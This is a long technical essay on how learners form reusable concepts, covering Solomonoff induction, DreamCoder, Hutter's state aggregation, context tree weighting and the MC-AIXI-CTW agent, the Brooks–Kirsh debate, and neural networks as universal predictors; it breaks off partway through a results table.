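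A learner can use compression to decide which parts to name. Writing out a 10-bit part three times takes 30 bits. Storing it once and calling it three times, at 5 bits a call, takes 25. A part that appears only once isn't worth storing. Solomonoff applied the same principle in a program that defined new symbols for short sequences in a text. As of 1986, this was the only program anyone had written specifically for his system.

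Learning when to use a part also matters. In one of Solomonoff's examples, a machine has to work out arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76". It has seven symbols, three that stand for the items before the colon and four that add, subtract, multiply and divide. The rule "take the first item, take the second, add" is three symbols long, so it starts with a probability of 1/343. After many examples, the machine learns that its solutions almost always begin with the first and second items, and that they add when the third item is "+", so the probability of the right rule rises to nearly one. The machine learned this regularity itself, but Solomonoff had supplied the addition operation.

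In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff estimates how much time a learner could save by compressing its past solutions. A program with a probability of $10^{-16}$ that takes a microsecond to test would take more than 300 years to find. If past solutions reveal enough regularities to halve the program's length in bits, its probability rises to $10^{-8}$, and the search takes 100 seconds.

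He thought that halving was realistic, because a text compressor had reduced a file of program code to less than a sixth of its size. Much of that reduction came from compressing long function names, which doesn't help find new programs, so he guessed that the useful part was a factor of two or three. Even this may be optimistic for the hardest problems, because if a solution depends on a new idea, past solutions do least to shorten the code for that idea.

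### Why the ideal predictor needs no library

An ideal predictor gets the benefit of a library of routines without building one. Programs that reuse a routine from an earlier solution are shorter than programs that write it out again, so they have more weight in the predictor's mixture, which makes the routine more probable in later solutions.

Solomonoff describes a learner that takes one problem at a time and replaces its universal machine after each one. The new machine makes the same predictions about the next problem that the old machine would make if it considered both problems together. Finding the exact replacement takes far too long, so a practical learner has to approximate it, for example by adding names for useful routines. This library of routines makes up for the learner's inability to reconsider its whole history every time.

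### Who finds the parts first

A library shortens the search only once it contains the parts a problem needs. A learner that starts without the four parts in the earlier example has to search through a trillion programs to find all four at once. A teacher can prevent this by first setting four easier problems that each need only one of the parts. Each easier problem has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates of the right length, and the final problem then has 65,536 combinations to search, so the learner tests fewer than 70,000 programs in total.

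Solomonoff's advice for designing lessons relies on the trainer knowing which parts a hard problem needs. The trainer starts with a difficult problem that they can already solve, breaks the solution into simpler functions, and sets problems that require each function. The learner then works through these problems from simplest to hardest. If it still gets stuck, the trainer can program the missing function directly, which Solomonoff called "brain surgery". The trainer therefore chooses nearly all the concepts, leaving the learner to find the code for each function.

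Schmidhuber's OOPS, a system from 2002 that resembles Solomonoff's, provides some experimental evidence that learned concepts can shorten search. It keeps successful programs in a part of memory that it can't change, and later programs can call them. OOPS learned a single program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves, so the system needed a general method rather than a list of moves. It benefited from first solving simpler tasks, chosen by the experimenters, about a small formal language.

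*Gigamachine* (2017), a paper on another system in this tradition, recommends giving the system as many suitable basic operations as possible at the start, because it would take a long time to discover them itself.

It is much less clear how a learner could find concepts that no teacher has. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* reports Alex Solomonoff's suggestion that the learner could run short searches on every available piece of data and use the few regularities it found as its first lessons. He expected this to be very slow, because there are "a million ways" to cut data into pieces and the learner would also have to search for a good one. The theory of natural latents has a similar gap, since it starts with data that someone has already divided into pieces, such as individual drinks.

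### Too many possible categories

Without a teacher, a learner also has to choose from an enormous number of possible categories. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* with the category of good days for playing tennis. Each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy; warm or cold; humid or not; and windy or not, which makes 24 kinds of day.

For each feature, one simple type of rule either requires a particular value or ignores the feature, as in "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". There are 109 rules of this type, including one that rejects every day. But a category can be any set of the 24 kinds of day, so there are $2^{24}$ possible categories, or nearly 17 million. Most of these have no shorter description than a list of their members. The simple rules also leave out some reasonable categories, such as days that are either sunny or warm.

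The gap widens quickly as the number of features grows. With forty yes-or-no features, there are about $10^{19}$ simple rules. If each example rules out half of those that remain, 64 examples are enough to find the right one. The same features allow $2^{2^{40}}$ categories, a number with more than 300 billion digits. A learner that gave all of them equal weight would have to see all of the trillion or so possible examples, because half of the categories that fit the data would include any given unseen example and half would exclude it, leaving the learner no basis for a guess.

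Yudkowsky concludes that a learner has to favour simple categories, and that most of its work is ruling out categories before it sees any evidence. A universal predictor favours simple categories without excluding any computable one. If a 100-bit program generates the labelled examples, the earlier bound allows the predictor at most 100 wrong guesses, so the number of categories doesn't prevent an ideal learner from learning quickly. The difficulty for a real learner is searching through $2^{100}$ programs.

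Yudkowsky also remarks that someone who already had the right probabilities would have everything they needed for inference and no reason to draw category boundaries. An ideal predictor is nearly in that position.

Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people don't form categories only to make predictions. One imagined a collector of vanadium who can carry only small rocks, and who has a word for small rocks that contain the metal. The word is useful to the collector even though size and vanadium content are unrelated, so these rocks don't form a natural cluster. Yudkowsky replied that the word could support predictions, because such rocks turn up unusually often among those the collector brings home. But the collector's wish for a short name for these rocks came first, and a different collector would have needed a different word.

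### A program that builds its own library

Whether a category is simple depends on the language the learner uses to describe it. *DreamCoder*, a program-learning system, extends its own language as it solves problems. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a cycle with one waking phase and two sleep phases:

- While awake, the system tries to write programs that solve a set of tasks. A neural network looks at each task and proposes components that are likely to help.
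- In one sleep phase, the system looks through the programs it has found and adds new abstractions to its language.
- In the other, it trains the neural network on "fantasy" programs that it samples from its current language.

For example, suppose the system has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and adding one to every number. Both programs go through the list and change each item. If the system stores that shared procedure with a gap for the change, it can write the next program of this kind by filling the gap. The neural network can then learn to propose the procedure for tasks in which the input and output lists have the same length.

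This division of labour matches two requirements that Solomonoff set for his own system. The system had to find frequently used functions and give them high probabilities, and learn the contexts in which to apply each one. He reported that the second task, for which *DreamCoder* uses a neural network, was easy to specify in theory but hard to carry out quickly.

The designers tested the system on standard programming puzzles, drawing and building tasks, and problems in which it had to learn the basic vocabulary of recursive programming, vector algebra or physics. Its abstractions meet the definition of a concept, because the system stores each one separately and can reuse it in many programs. No one had to name them in advance. However, the designers supplied the starting language and the tasks, and a procedure can enter the library only if it helps with those tasks.

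The two sleep phases shorten the search in different ways. A new abstraction makes some programs shorter, while the neural network makes some components more probable for a particular task. The network could do this even if no abstractions were added to the library, so a fast search is not by itself evidence that the library is responsible.

### Grouping histories by the value of actions

AIXI's history never repeats, so it is never in exactly the same situation twice. This means that it also can't learn from what happened the last time. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) studies agents that avoid this problem by sorting histories into a limited number of states.

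The usual aim is to find states that form a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action contain all the information in the history that helps predict the next state and reward. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the position on the board is enough. For the earlier coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tosses are enough. A computer can plan efficiently in a small MDP, and the agent can learn one from experience because the states recur.

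Hutter's main result is that histories can share a state if each action has the same value after all of them, even if the resulting states don't form an MDP. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

For example, suppose a reward in the next cycle counts for 90% as much as a reward now. After one history, the agent receives a reward of 0.9 now, and after another, it receives nothing now and a reward of 1 in the next cycle. Both histories have a value of 0.9, so they can belong to the same state, even though the agent can't predict from that state what will happen next. Hutter constructs an artificial MDP that averages over the histories in each state. If the two histories get equal weight, the artificial MDP gives an immediate reward of 0.9 half the time and a delayed reward of 1 the other half. The value of the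 state is still 0.9, so planning in the artificial MDP gives the right answer.

In practice the values will agree only approximately. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each cycle's reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the previous one's. Let the values of any action in the same state differ by at most $g$, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the artificial MDP's values. One step of planning passes on an error of at most $\gamma\delta$ from the next step and adds at most $g$, so

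$$\delta \le g + \gamma\delta, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \delta \le \frac{g}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that relies on these values may choose an action up to $2\delta$ worse than the best one. If it makes such a mistake in every cycle, it loses at most $2g/(1-\gamma)^2$ in total.

### A limit on the number of states

Because no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, this reasoning leads to a limit on the number of states that any problem needs. The agent divides the range of possible values into small intervals and puts two histories in the same state if the value of every action falls in the same interval. If we allow it to lose at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible total reward, the number of states is at most about

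$$\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^{A},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. Nothing in this formula refers to the size or complexity of the environment. Replacing a camera of ten pixels with one of a million pixels leaves the limit unchanged. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts this with states that have to form an MDP, where adding more possible observations can spoil a set of states that worked before.

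The limit can still be very large. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 10%, each action has 2,000 intervals, so the limit is 4 million states for two actions and about $10^{33}$ for ten. Sultan Majeed and Hutter address this in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by turning each action into a series of smaller choices. For example, an agent can pick one of 1,024 actions by making ten yes-or-no choices in a row.

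Replacing each choice among 1,024 actions with ten two-option choices takes the agent through more situations. The limit applies to any problem, including this new one, so its exponent falls from 1,024 to 2. The agent needs narrower intervals, because small errors now add up over ten times as many choices, but with the numbers above the limit still drops from about $10^{3380}$ to tens of billions. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) shows that the original limit was also very loose and that a different way of grouping histories lowers it much further.

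These results prove that a good set of states exists for every problem, but they don't prove that an agent can find it with little computation. The grouping depends on the values of the actions under optimal play, and computing those values is the planning problem that the states were supposed to make easier. An agent could instead try out different groupings, but there are too many. The earlier agent with two actions and two possible responses has $4^{20} = 2^{40}$ histories of twenty cycles, so there are $2^{2^{40}}$ ways to sort them into two states, the same as the number of categories in Yudkowsky's example with forty features. Hutter shows how to learn the artificial MDP once the agent has a grouping, but he writes that it isn't clear whether his results will lead to better algorithms.

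The states also differ from ordinary concepts. A history in which the agent is about to lose a game of chess could share a state with one in which it is about to miss a train, if the values of its actions matched. This takes the vanadium collector's approach to an extreme, since the categories depend only on what the agent can gain. Each state also labels an entire history, so an agent with 4 million labels can reuse any of them when the same values recur, but it can't recognise a familiar part of a new situation.

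### Logical features for AIXI

An agent can have reusable parts if it builds its states from separate features. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) describe such an agent and test it on controlling an epidemic.

The epidemic spreads over a contact network, a map of who meets whom. The agent needs to simplify what it observes. If the network contains 1,000 people, and each day every person tests positive, tests negative or isn't tested, then a single day has $3^{1000}$, or about $10^{477}$, possible observations, and the agent will never see the same one twice. But ten yes-or-no features, such as "more than a tenth of today's tests were positive", divide all possible histories into at most 1,024 states.

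Yang-Zhao and colleagues express features in higher-order logic, a formal language in which one property can refer to others. For example, one could combine "tested positive", "is in contact with" and "more than half of" into the property that more than half of a person's contacts tested positive, and then build a feature for whether more than 50 people have that property. A computer can generate long lists of features by combining such pieces.

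The agent then has to decide which features to keep. Yang-Zhao and colleagues adapt a criterion that Hutter had proposed for choosing states. It favours features that make the record of states and rewards short, so a feature has to help predict rewards by enough to offset the bits needed to record it. Suppose the rewards in a long record take 1,000 bits to describe without any features. A feature for a high infection rate changes rarely, so it might take only 100 bits to record and reduce the description of the rewards to 400 bits. The total falls to 500 bits, so the agent keeps the feature. A feature for whether one particular person tested positive might take another 300 bits to record and save only 10 bits on the rewards, so the agent rejects it.

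Once it has its features, the agent learns by exact Bayesian updating over a large class of models, using a generalised form of context tree weighting, a fast method of averaging many predictors. It can then use any of several planning methods. Yang-Zhao and colleagues report that the agent performed well in experiments on large contact networks. The logical features let it consider a much wider range of models than earlier approximations of AIXI, including models in which the distant past matters.

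These features are closer to concepts than Hutter's states are, because the agent can record each one separately and the same feature contributes to many different states. The designers supply the logical language and its basic terms, the computer combines these terms, and the agent's experience determines which combinations are kept.

Most of the reduction in search comes from the choice of language, which the designers make before the agent has seen any data. With forty candidate features, the agent has $2^{40}$ possible subsets to choose from, which is vastly fewer than $2^{2^{40}}$ but still far too many to test one by one. If the designers leave out the idea of contact between people, the agent can't build a feature for having mostly infected contacts, however much experience it gains.

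## Fast approximations that use no learned concepts

If designers limit an agent to hypotheses it can average with a short calculation, it does not need to search for good features. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, works this way. Yang-Zhao and colleagues' epidemic agent uses a version that works with logical features, but the original uses only the most recent bits of the history.

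### Predicting from the last few bits

A prediction suffix tree is a rule for predicting the next bit. It branches on whether the last bit of the history is 0 or 1, and each branch either stops or goes on to the bit before, up to a maximum depth $D$. Where a branch stops, a leaf holds the probability that a 1 comes next. Each leaf corresponds to one possible ending of the history, called a context. For example, a tree with three leaves might predict a 1 with probability 0.9 if the history ends in 1, 0.3 if it ends in 10 (as 1110 does), and 0.5 if it ends in 00.

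The predictor learns these probabilities by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context so far, it estimates the probability of a 1 as

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

This is the formula from the coin example with slightly different starting weights.

The right tree is also unknown, so the predictor averages over all trees of depth at most $D$. A tree's starting weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits that describe its shape, one for each place where the tree could either stop or split. Larger trees therefore start with less weight, just as longer programs do in the universal prior.

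Context tree weighting calculates this average without listing the trees. For each context $s$, let $K_s$ be the probability that the counting formula gives to all the bits that have followed $s$. At the maximum depth, $P_s = K_s$. For shorter contexts,

$$P_s = \tfrac{1}{2}K_s + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{0s}P_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that add one earlier bit to $s$. The first term covers the trees that stop at $s$, and the second covers those that split further. After a split, any choice of tree on one side can go with any choice on the other, so the sum over all pairs is the product of two smaller sums. At the top, where the context is empty, $P$ is the average over every tree.

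### A depth of two, by hand

Suppose the history is 0011001100 and the maximum depth is two. The first two bits serve as the starting context, which leaves eight bits to predict. Each two-bit context comes before two of these bits, which are both 1 after 00 and 01 and both 0 after 11 and 10. In each context, the counting formula gives the first bit a probability of 1/2 and the second 3/4, so $K_s$ is 3/8.

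| Context | What followed it | Stop here | Split further | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each two-bit context | The same bit twice | 0.375 | – | 0.375 |
| Each one-bit context | Two 0s and two 1s | 0.0234 | 0.375² = 0.1406 | 0.0820 |
| Empty context | Four 0s and four 1s | 0.00107 | 0.0820² = 0.00673 | 0.00390 |

The last figure, 0.00390, is the probability that the whole mixture assigned to the eight bits. It is almost exactly the probability of getting them from fair coin tosses, because the predictor was still learning the pattern. To predict the next bit, we add a 1 to the history and repeat the calculation, which gives 0.00291. Dividing this by 0.00390 gives a probability of 0.75 that the pattern continues with a 1.

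There are five trees of depth at most two. The one that splits everywhere started with 1/8 of the weight and now has 63%. On its own it would give the next 1 a probability of 5/6, but averaging in the smaller trees moves the prediction closer to one half.

### Why the calculation is fast

A tree of depth at most $D$ is either a single leaf or a pair of trees of depth at most $D-1$. The number of trees at each depth limit is therefore the square of the number at the previous limit, plus one, which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths zero to five. But a new bit changes the counts only along one path, from the empty context to the longest one that matches the history. This path has six contexts at depth five. At depth 96 it has only 97, although the number of trees has about $10^{28}$ digits.

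The sum over trees can be factored, like the sum over programs that share an opening. Here factoring accounts for the entire saving, because every tree that stops at a given context uses the same stored counts.

Since the average is exact, the usual bound for mixtures applies. If the true source is a tree with $L$ leaves, the extra log loss after $n$ bits (where $n$ is at least $L$) is at most

$$\Gamma + L\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{n}{L} + 1\right).$$

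For a source with four two-bit contexts, the bound is about 47 bits over the first million bits. If the source isn't a tree of limited depth, the bound may guarantee very little.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) used this method in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* to build what they called the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's mixture of programs with a mixture of trees, and it samples possible futures at random instead of searching all of them.

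The agent writes its actions, observations and rewards as one long string of bits. It uses a separate context tree to predict each bit of the percept. One tree might learn to predict whether there is a wall ahead, and another might learn to predict the last bit of the reward. The contexts include actions, but the agent doesn't need to predict actions because it chooses them.

The planner is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating random futures. (Its search tree, made of possible futures, is separate from the context trees.) Each simulation has four stages:

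- Starting from the present, the planner follows a path through the futures it has already simulated.
- When it reaches the edge of the search tree, it adds a new point.
- From there it chooses actions at random until it reaches a fixed horizon.
- It then uses the total reward to update the average at every point on the path.

In the first stage, the planner has to balance actions that have done well against actions it has hardly tried. It picks the action with the highest value of

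$$\frac{\text{average total reward}}{\text{largest possible range}} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}},$$

where $T$ is the number of visits to this point, $T_a$ is the number of times the planner has tried action $a$ there, and $C$ sets how much it explores. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the planner has visited a point 100 times. One action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 tries, and another has 0.5 after 10 tries. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the planner tries the second one next. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values that a full search would give.

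The context trees generate the imagined percepts one bit at a time, sampling each bit with the probability that the mixture gives it, and update their counts as if the percepts had really happened. An imagined observation can therefore change what the agent expects later in the same simulation, which lets the planner account for the benefit of gathering information. After each simulation, the agent reverses these updates.

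This only works within the horizon, which was 2 to 12 cycles in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore also made the agent act at random some of the time, and less often as it gained experience.

### Scores on eight small problems

The test problems were small, but the agent had to learn each one from nothing while acting in it. In Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and finding the gold gains 10. Opening a door after one sound loses 6.5 points on average, but opening it after two matching sounds gains 6.7, so the agent has to remember what it heard. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door.

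The table shows the agent's average reward per cycle, and how much experience and computing time it needed to play nearly optimally on an ordinary workstation of the time.

| Problem | Average reward | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
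| 4 × 4 grid with no useful observations | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. This averages 0.25 per round, which is what the agent scored. In noughts and crosses, the agent's opponent moved at random. A win gives a reward of 2 and takes at least three moves, so no strategy can average more than 0.67 per move. Kuhn poker uses only three cards, and the best possible average against the agent's opponent there is 1/18, or 0.056.

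Veness and colleagues also replaced the planner with a simpler one that tries each possible first action, follows it with random actions and picks the first action with the best average result. The score hardly changed on most problems, but on Extended Tiger it fell from 3.97 to −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever. They concluded that, for problems like these, learning an accurate model usually mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

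### Pacman with limited sight

The hardest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The player moves through a 17 × 17 maze, eats food pellets and avoids four ghosts. In each cycle the agent received only 16 bits, not a view of the whole maze. The bits encoded which neighbouring cells were walls, in which directions the agent could see a ghost or food, how close the nearest food was by smell, and whether a power pill was active.

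A full search four cycles ahead would have to compare about $5 \times 10^{21}$ sequences of actions and observations, even without counting different rewards. The agent played reasonably well with 500 simulations per move, and its score rose with experience and with the number of simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the paper lists no reward for catching one.

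The agent also moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, probably because its memory is short. Each cycle adds 26 bits to the history, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles. The last four cycles could look the same almost anywhere in a long empty corridor.

### Later direct approximations

Veness and colleagues were optimistic that their approach would scale up, but acknowledged that the agent could not realistically handle real images or sound. Later direct approximations of AIXI made modest progress. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared AIXI with several of its variants in mazes small enough to run in a web browser. The standard maze was a 10 × 10 grid with one hidden dispenser that gave a reward three quarters of the time. The thesis kept the Monte Carlo planner but replaced the context trees with models built for these mazes.

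One model had a hypothesis for each place where the dispenser could be. Another treated every cell separately, so finding a dispenser in one cell did not change the agent's expectations about the others. The agent using the second model kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser, and it earned less. The first model worked better because its designer had included the fact that there was exactly one dispenser.

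Yang-Zhao and colleagues' epidemic agent was a more ambitious successor. Its logical features are yes-or-no questions about the whole history, and Veness and colleagues had already pointed out that the fast recursion still works when such questions replace the recent bits. Neural networks had far surpassed all these agents by then, having reached a human level at many Atari video games by 2015.

### Whether a context is a concept

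A context has several features of a concept. The agent stores counts for it, recognises it by matching a few bits and uses it again whenever those bits recur. Contexts are also discrete, because each tree sorts all histories into separate cells. But the agent uses each set of counts to predict only one particular bit, and it can't combine contexts to describe a new situation.

Veness and colleagues write that the Pacman agent had learned "a number of important concepts", such as running away from ghosts. This is fair on the ability view, but on the representational view, the agent has many separate records of what happened after particular strings of bits, and no single part of it is about ghosts. For example, the seven bits about food have 128 possible combinations. If those bits come between the ghost bits and the bit the agent is predicting, a tree has to split on all of them before it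 reaches the ghost bits. The agent may then have to learn that a nearby ghost is dangerous up to 128 separate times, once for each combination.

This happens only when the irrelevant bits are more recent than the relevant ones, since a tree can stop before it reaches irrelevant bits further back. Smaller trees also pool the counts of neighbouring contexts, so the predictor can rely on them while the larger trees have little data. But pooling can't help when the rule depends entirely on the older bit.

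Suppose each bit copies the one ten places earlier, with occasional errors. A predictor that used only that earlier bit would need two cells, and its extra loss would be at most 21 bits in the first million. A suffix tree must also split on the nine bits in between, so it needs 1,024 leaves, and the bound rises to about 8,200 bits. If each bit instead copies the one twenty places earlier, the tree needs more than a million leaves. After a million bits, the average context has occurred only about once, so the predictor has learned almost nothing. Each irrelevant bit doubles the number of contexts and roughly doubles the data needed.

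Tiger has a similar problem on a smaller scale. One sound from the left cancels one from the right, so hearing left, right, left gives the same evidence as hearing left once. After five sounds, an agent that kept a running total would have to learn about six situations, while one using a suffix tree would have to learn about 32 sequences. The suffix-tree agent did well anyway because good play needs only a few sounds.

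An agent that can ignore irrelevant bits doesn't always perform better. Veness and colleagues compared their context-tree agent with U-Tree, an older agent that can split histories on any single bit of an observation and skip the rest. The context-tree agent matched or beat U-Tree on all eight small problems. U-Tree often learned from less data because it had fewer states, but it spent so long testing possible splits that it could complete only 50,000 cycles in two days. It could also settle permanently on a poor set of states. On problems this small, the context-tree agent used less computation to learn the same thing many times than U-Tree used to find out which bits to ignore.

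### Brooks's case against representation

The question of how much an agent can do without concepts predates these experiments. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that wandered around offices without supervision. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes each robot as many simple activities running in parallel, such as avoiding obstacles. Each activity was connected directly to the robot's sensors and motors, and the robot had no central model of the world.

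In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) sets out and then criticises Brooks's reasons for avoiding detailed models. Such a model takes a long time to build and soon becomes out of date, whereas a robot can look again when it needs a fact. The robot also needs only the few features that matter for its current task. A robot collecting drinks cans could start to move its hand whenever its view stops moving and it detects a streak of red, without recognising the can as an object. On this approach, the main design problem is deciding which activity should take control at each moment. According to Kirsh, Brooks claims that 97% of human activity works this way.

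### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh agrees that perception alone can guide more behaviour than people usually think. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player can see whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never makes a later one impossible to place. But he argues that perception is not enough for five kinds of task:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for things one can't currently perceive
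- following advice or a recipe, which someone else wrote from another point of view
- solving problems, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator
- creative activities, such as conversation and music

Kirsh's definition of a concept is close to the one used here. On his definition, an agent has the concept RED if it can recognise what red apples and red paint have in common, and can consider whether something else might be red. He distinguishes concepts from simpler internal representations, such as an edge that a vision system detects and uses only for its next calculation.

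He also argues that concepts make learning easier. A robot could use a table that lists the right grip for every kind of object. But if the grip also depends on hardness, smoothness and weight, with ten levels of each, every kind of object needs 1,000 entries. A controller that relies on a can's red streak won't work for a coffee cup. Two objects can differ in almost every detail and still need the same grip, and the similarity is easy to find only if the robot describes them with a few well-chosen features.

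### How the tree model bears on the dispute

The context-tree agent fits neither position neatly. It has no concepts in Kirsh's sense, but unlike Brooks's robots, it uses an internal model to look ahead. Extended Tiger shows the benefit of looking ahead. After standing up, the agent can't perceive anything that indicates where the tiger is, so it can't simply look again, and the planner that looked only one action ahead did badly.

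Some of the agent's successes also count against Kirsh's list of tasks, because it played well against other agents and prepared for things it could not perceive without using concepts for either. However, its opponents followed fixed strategies, and the relevant past was short. Kirsh had allowed that simple machines might cope when the future is a simple function of the present, "possibly Markovian". Veness and colleagues proved that their predictor converges under a similar condition. The type of task therefore seems less important than how much of the past matters and how many irrelevant details come with it.

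His argument about learning holds up much better. The context-tree agent is in effect a table of endings, and it fails where he said a table would. In noughts and crosses, it has to learn about a position and its mirror image separately, because nothing in the trees relates them. With images, almost every bit is irrelevant to any particular prediction, so the number of contexts grows far beyond any possible amount of data.

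Brooks could object that these tests leave out the real world, since he wanted to do without engineered environments as well as explicit representations (Jordanous, 2020). *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that real software environments such as operating systems and databases can also test complete agents, and are cheaper to experiment with. The small games used here are much simpler than an office or an operating system. In Pacman, the designers gave the agent one bit for each direction in which a ghost was visible, so they had already separated ghosts from everything else on the screen. Kirsh made the same point about robots built from simple detectors, whose designers use concepts to decide what the detectors should respond to.

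Taking advice may be the clearest case for Kirsh's argument, but none of the experiments tested whether an agent could do it. To tell the Pacman agent that ghosts are harmless after a power pill, someone would have to find every context that includes a visible ghost and an active pill, and change the counts in each one.

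## Neural networks as approximations, and whether they form concepts

Context tree weighting is fast because its designers allowed it only one kind of hypothesis. A neural network starts with far fewer restrictions. It is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time to make the network's predictions more accurate. Nobody specifies in advance which parts of the history matter. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, much as Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit. Some researchers therefore think that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, approximates Solomonoff induction.

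The claim comes in two forms. The first is that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data, much as the universal prior favours short programs. The second is that when a trained network with fixed weights reads a new sequence, its predictions shift as if it were updating a mixture of hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

In an online discussion, one critic dismissed AIXI as a model of intelligence because no real mind can consider every possible world. The critic held that intelligence consists of finding and using abstractions, which minds do because their resources are limited. A second participant had once agreed, believing that searching simple hypotheses first would need a very special algorithm, which AIXI leaves out. They had since concluded that many ordinary search methods favour simplicity almost by accident, and suspected that both forms of the claim were true.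 They still wanted to understand how networks learn to use abstractions, but no longer thought that a theory of intelligence without abstraction was missing most of the subject. A third participant was willing to grant the first form of the claim but doubted the second.

### Simple functions from random weights

In the universal prior, a 5-bit program gets a weight of 1/32 because the random bits that come after it make no difference. Neural networks may favor simple functions for a similar reason. Suppose we store all the weights of a tiny network in 20 bits, and fixing five of those bits is enough to make it compute a simple function. Then at least $2^{15}$ of the $2^{20}$ possible settings compute that function. A function that needs all 20 bits comes from only one setting, so random weights produce the simple function at least 32,768 times as often.

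Sterkenburg discusses a test of this idea that Mingard and colleagues published in 2025. They studied networks that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no, and asked how often random weights produce each function. The probability of a function roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is an estimate of its complexity from Lempel-Ziv compression, a method that shortens repeated passages. By this rule, a function with a complexity of 20 bits appears about $10^{24}$ times as often as one with a complexity of 100 bits. The results changed little when they drew the random weights in different ways.

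A bias toward simplicity would help a network learn if patterns in real data are simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg finds this interesting, but doubts that Solomonoff induction adds anything to the explanation. Each compressor measures simplicity in its own way, and the result can be far from Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program can print all the digits of pi, but the digits contain almost no repetition for a compressor to exploit.

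*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a stronger claim about training. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights to the error that training tries to reduce. Suppose training found the weights that minimize the sum of error and penalty. The paper's theorem states that the resulting function gives a two-part code, and that the ratio of this code's length to that of the shortest two-part code approaches one as task complexity grows without limit.

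The theorem describes the best possible weights, which real training may never find. The penalty also has to grow with the logarithm of the shortest code's length, which no general method can compute. A ratio close to one can still mean a large difference, since a code 1% longer than a million-bit optimum contains 10,000 extra bits. Even a perfect version would select a single function, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over every program that fits the data.

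### Networks trained on random programs

A network can learn to average the predictions of different sources if it trains on many of them. Suppose we train one on the two programs from the first example. The shorter program alternates forever, and the longer one switches to 1s after ten bits. If we choose programs by tossing coins, the shorter one turns up eight times as often, so the bit after 0101010101 is a 0 in eight cases out of nine. A network that gives 0 a probability of 8/9 has an average log loss of 0.50 bits at that step, while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.75. The best prediction is 8/9, which is also what Bayes' rule gives, but the network learns it only by matching how often a 0 comes next in training.

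The same reasoning applies to any collection of sources. A network with the lowest possible average loss makes exactly the same predictions as a mixture of those sources, each weighted by how often it appears in training.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues applied this to the output of random programs in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each one for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers adjusted the odds of each instruction, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that the ideal predictor is still universal after such an adjustment.

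They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences per network. The two most successful kinds were transformers, which can look back at every earlier symbol, and LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. For comparison, they repeated the training on two simpler sources.

| Source of the sequences | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
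| Random prediction suffix trees | Context tree weighting, which is ideal for this source | The large transformer and large LSTM matched it |
| Fifteen tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | The large transformer did best |
| Random programs | An upper limit on Solomonoff induction's loss | All the networks did better than the limit |

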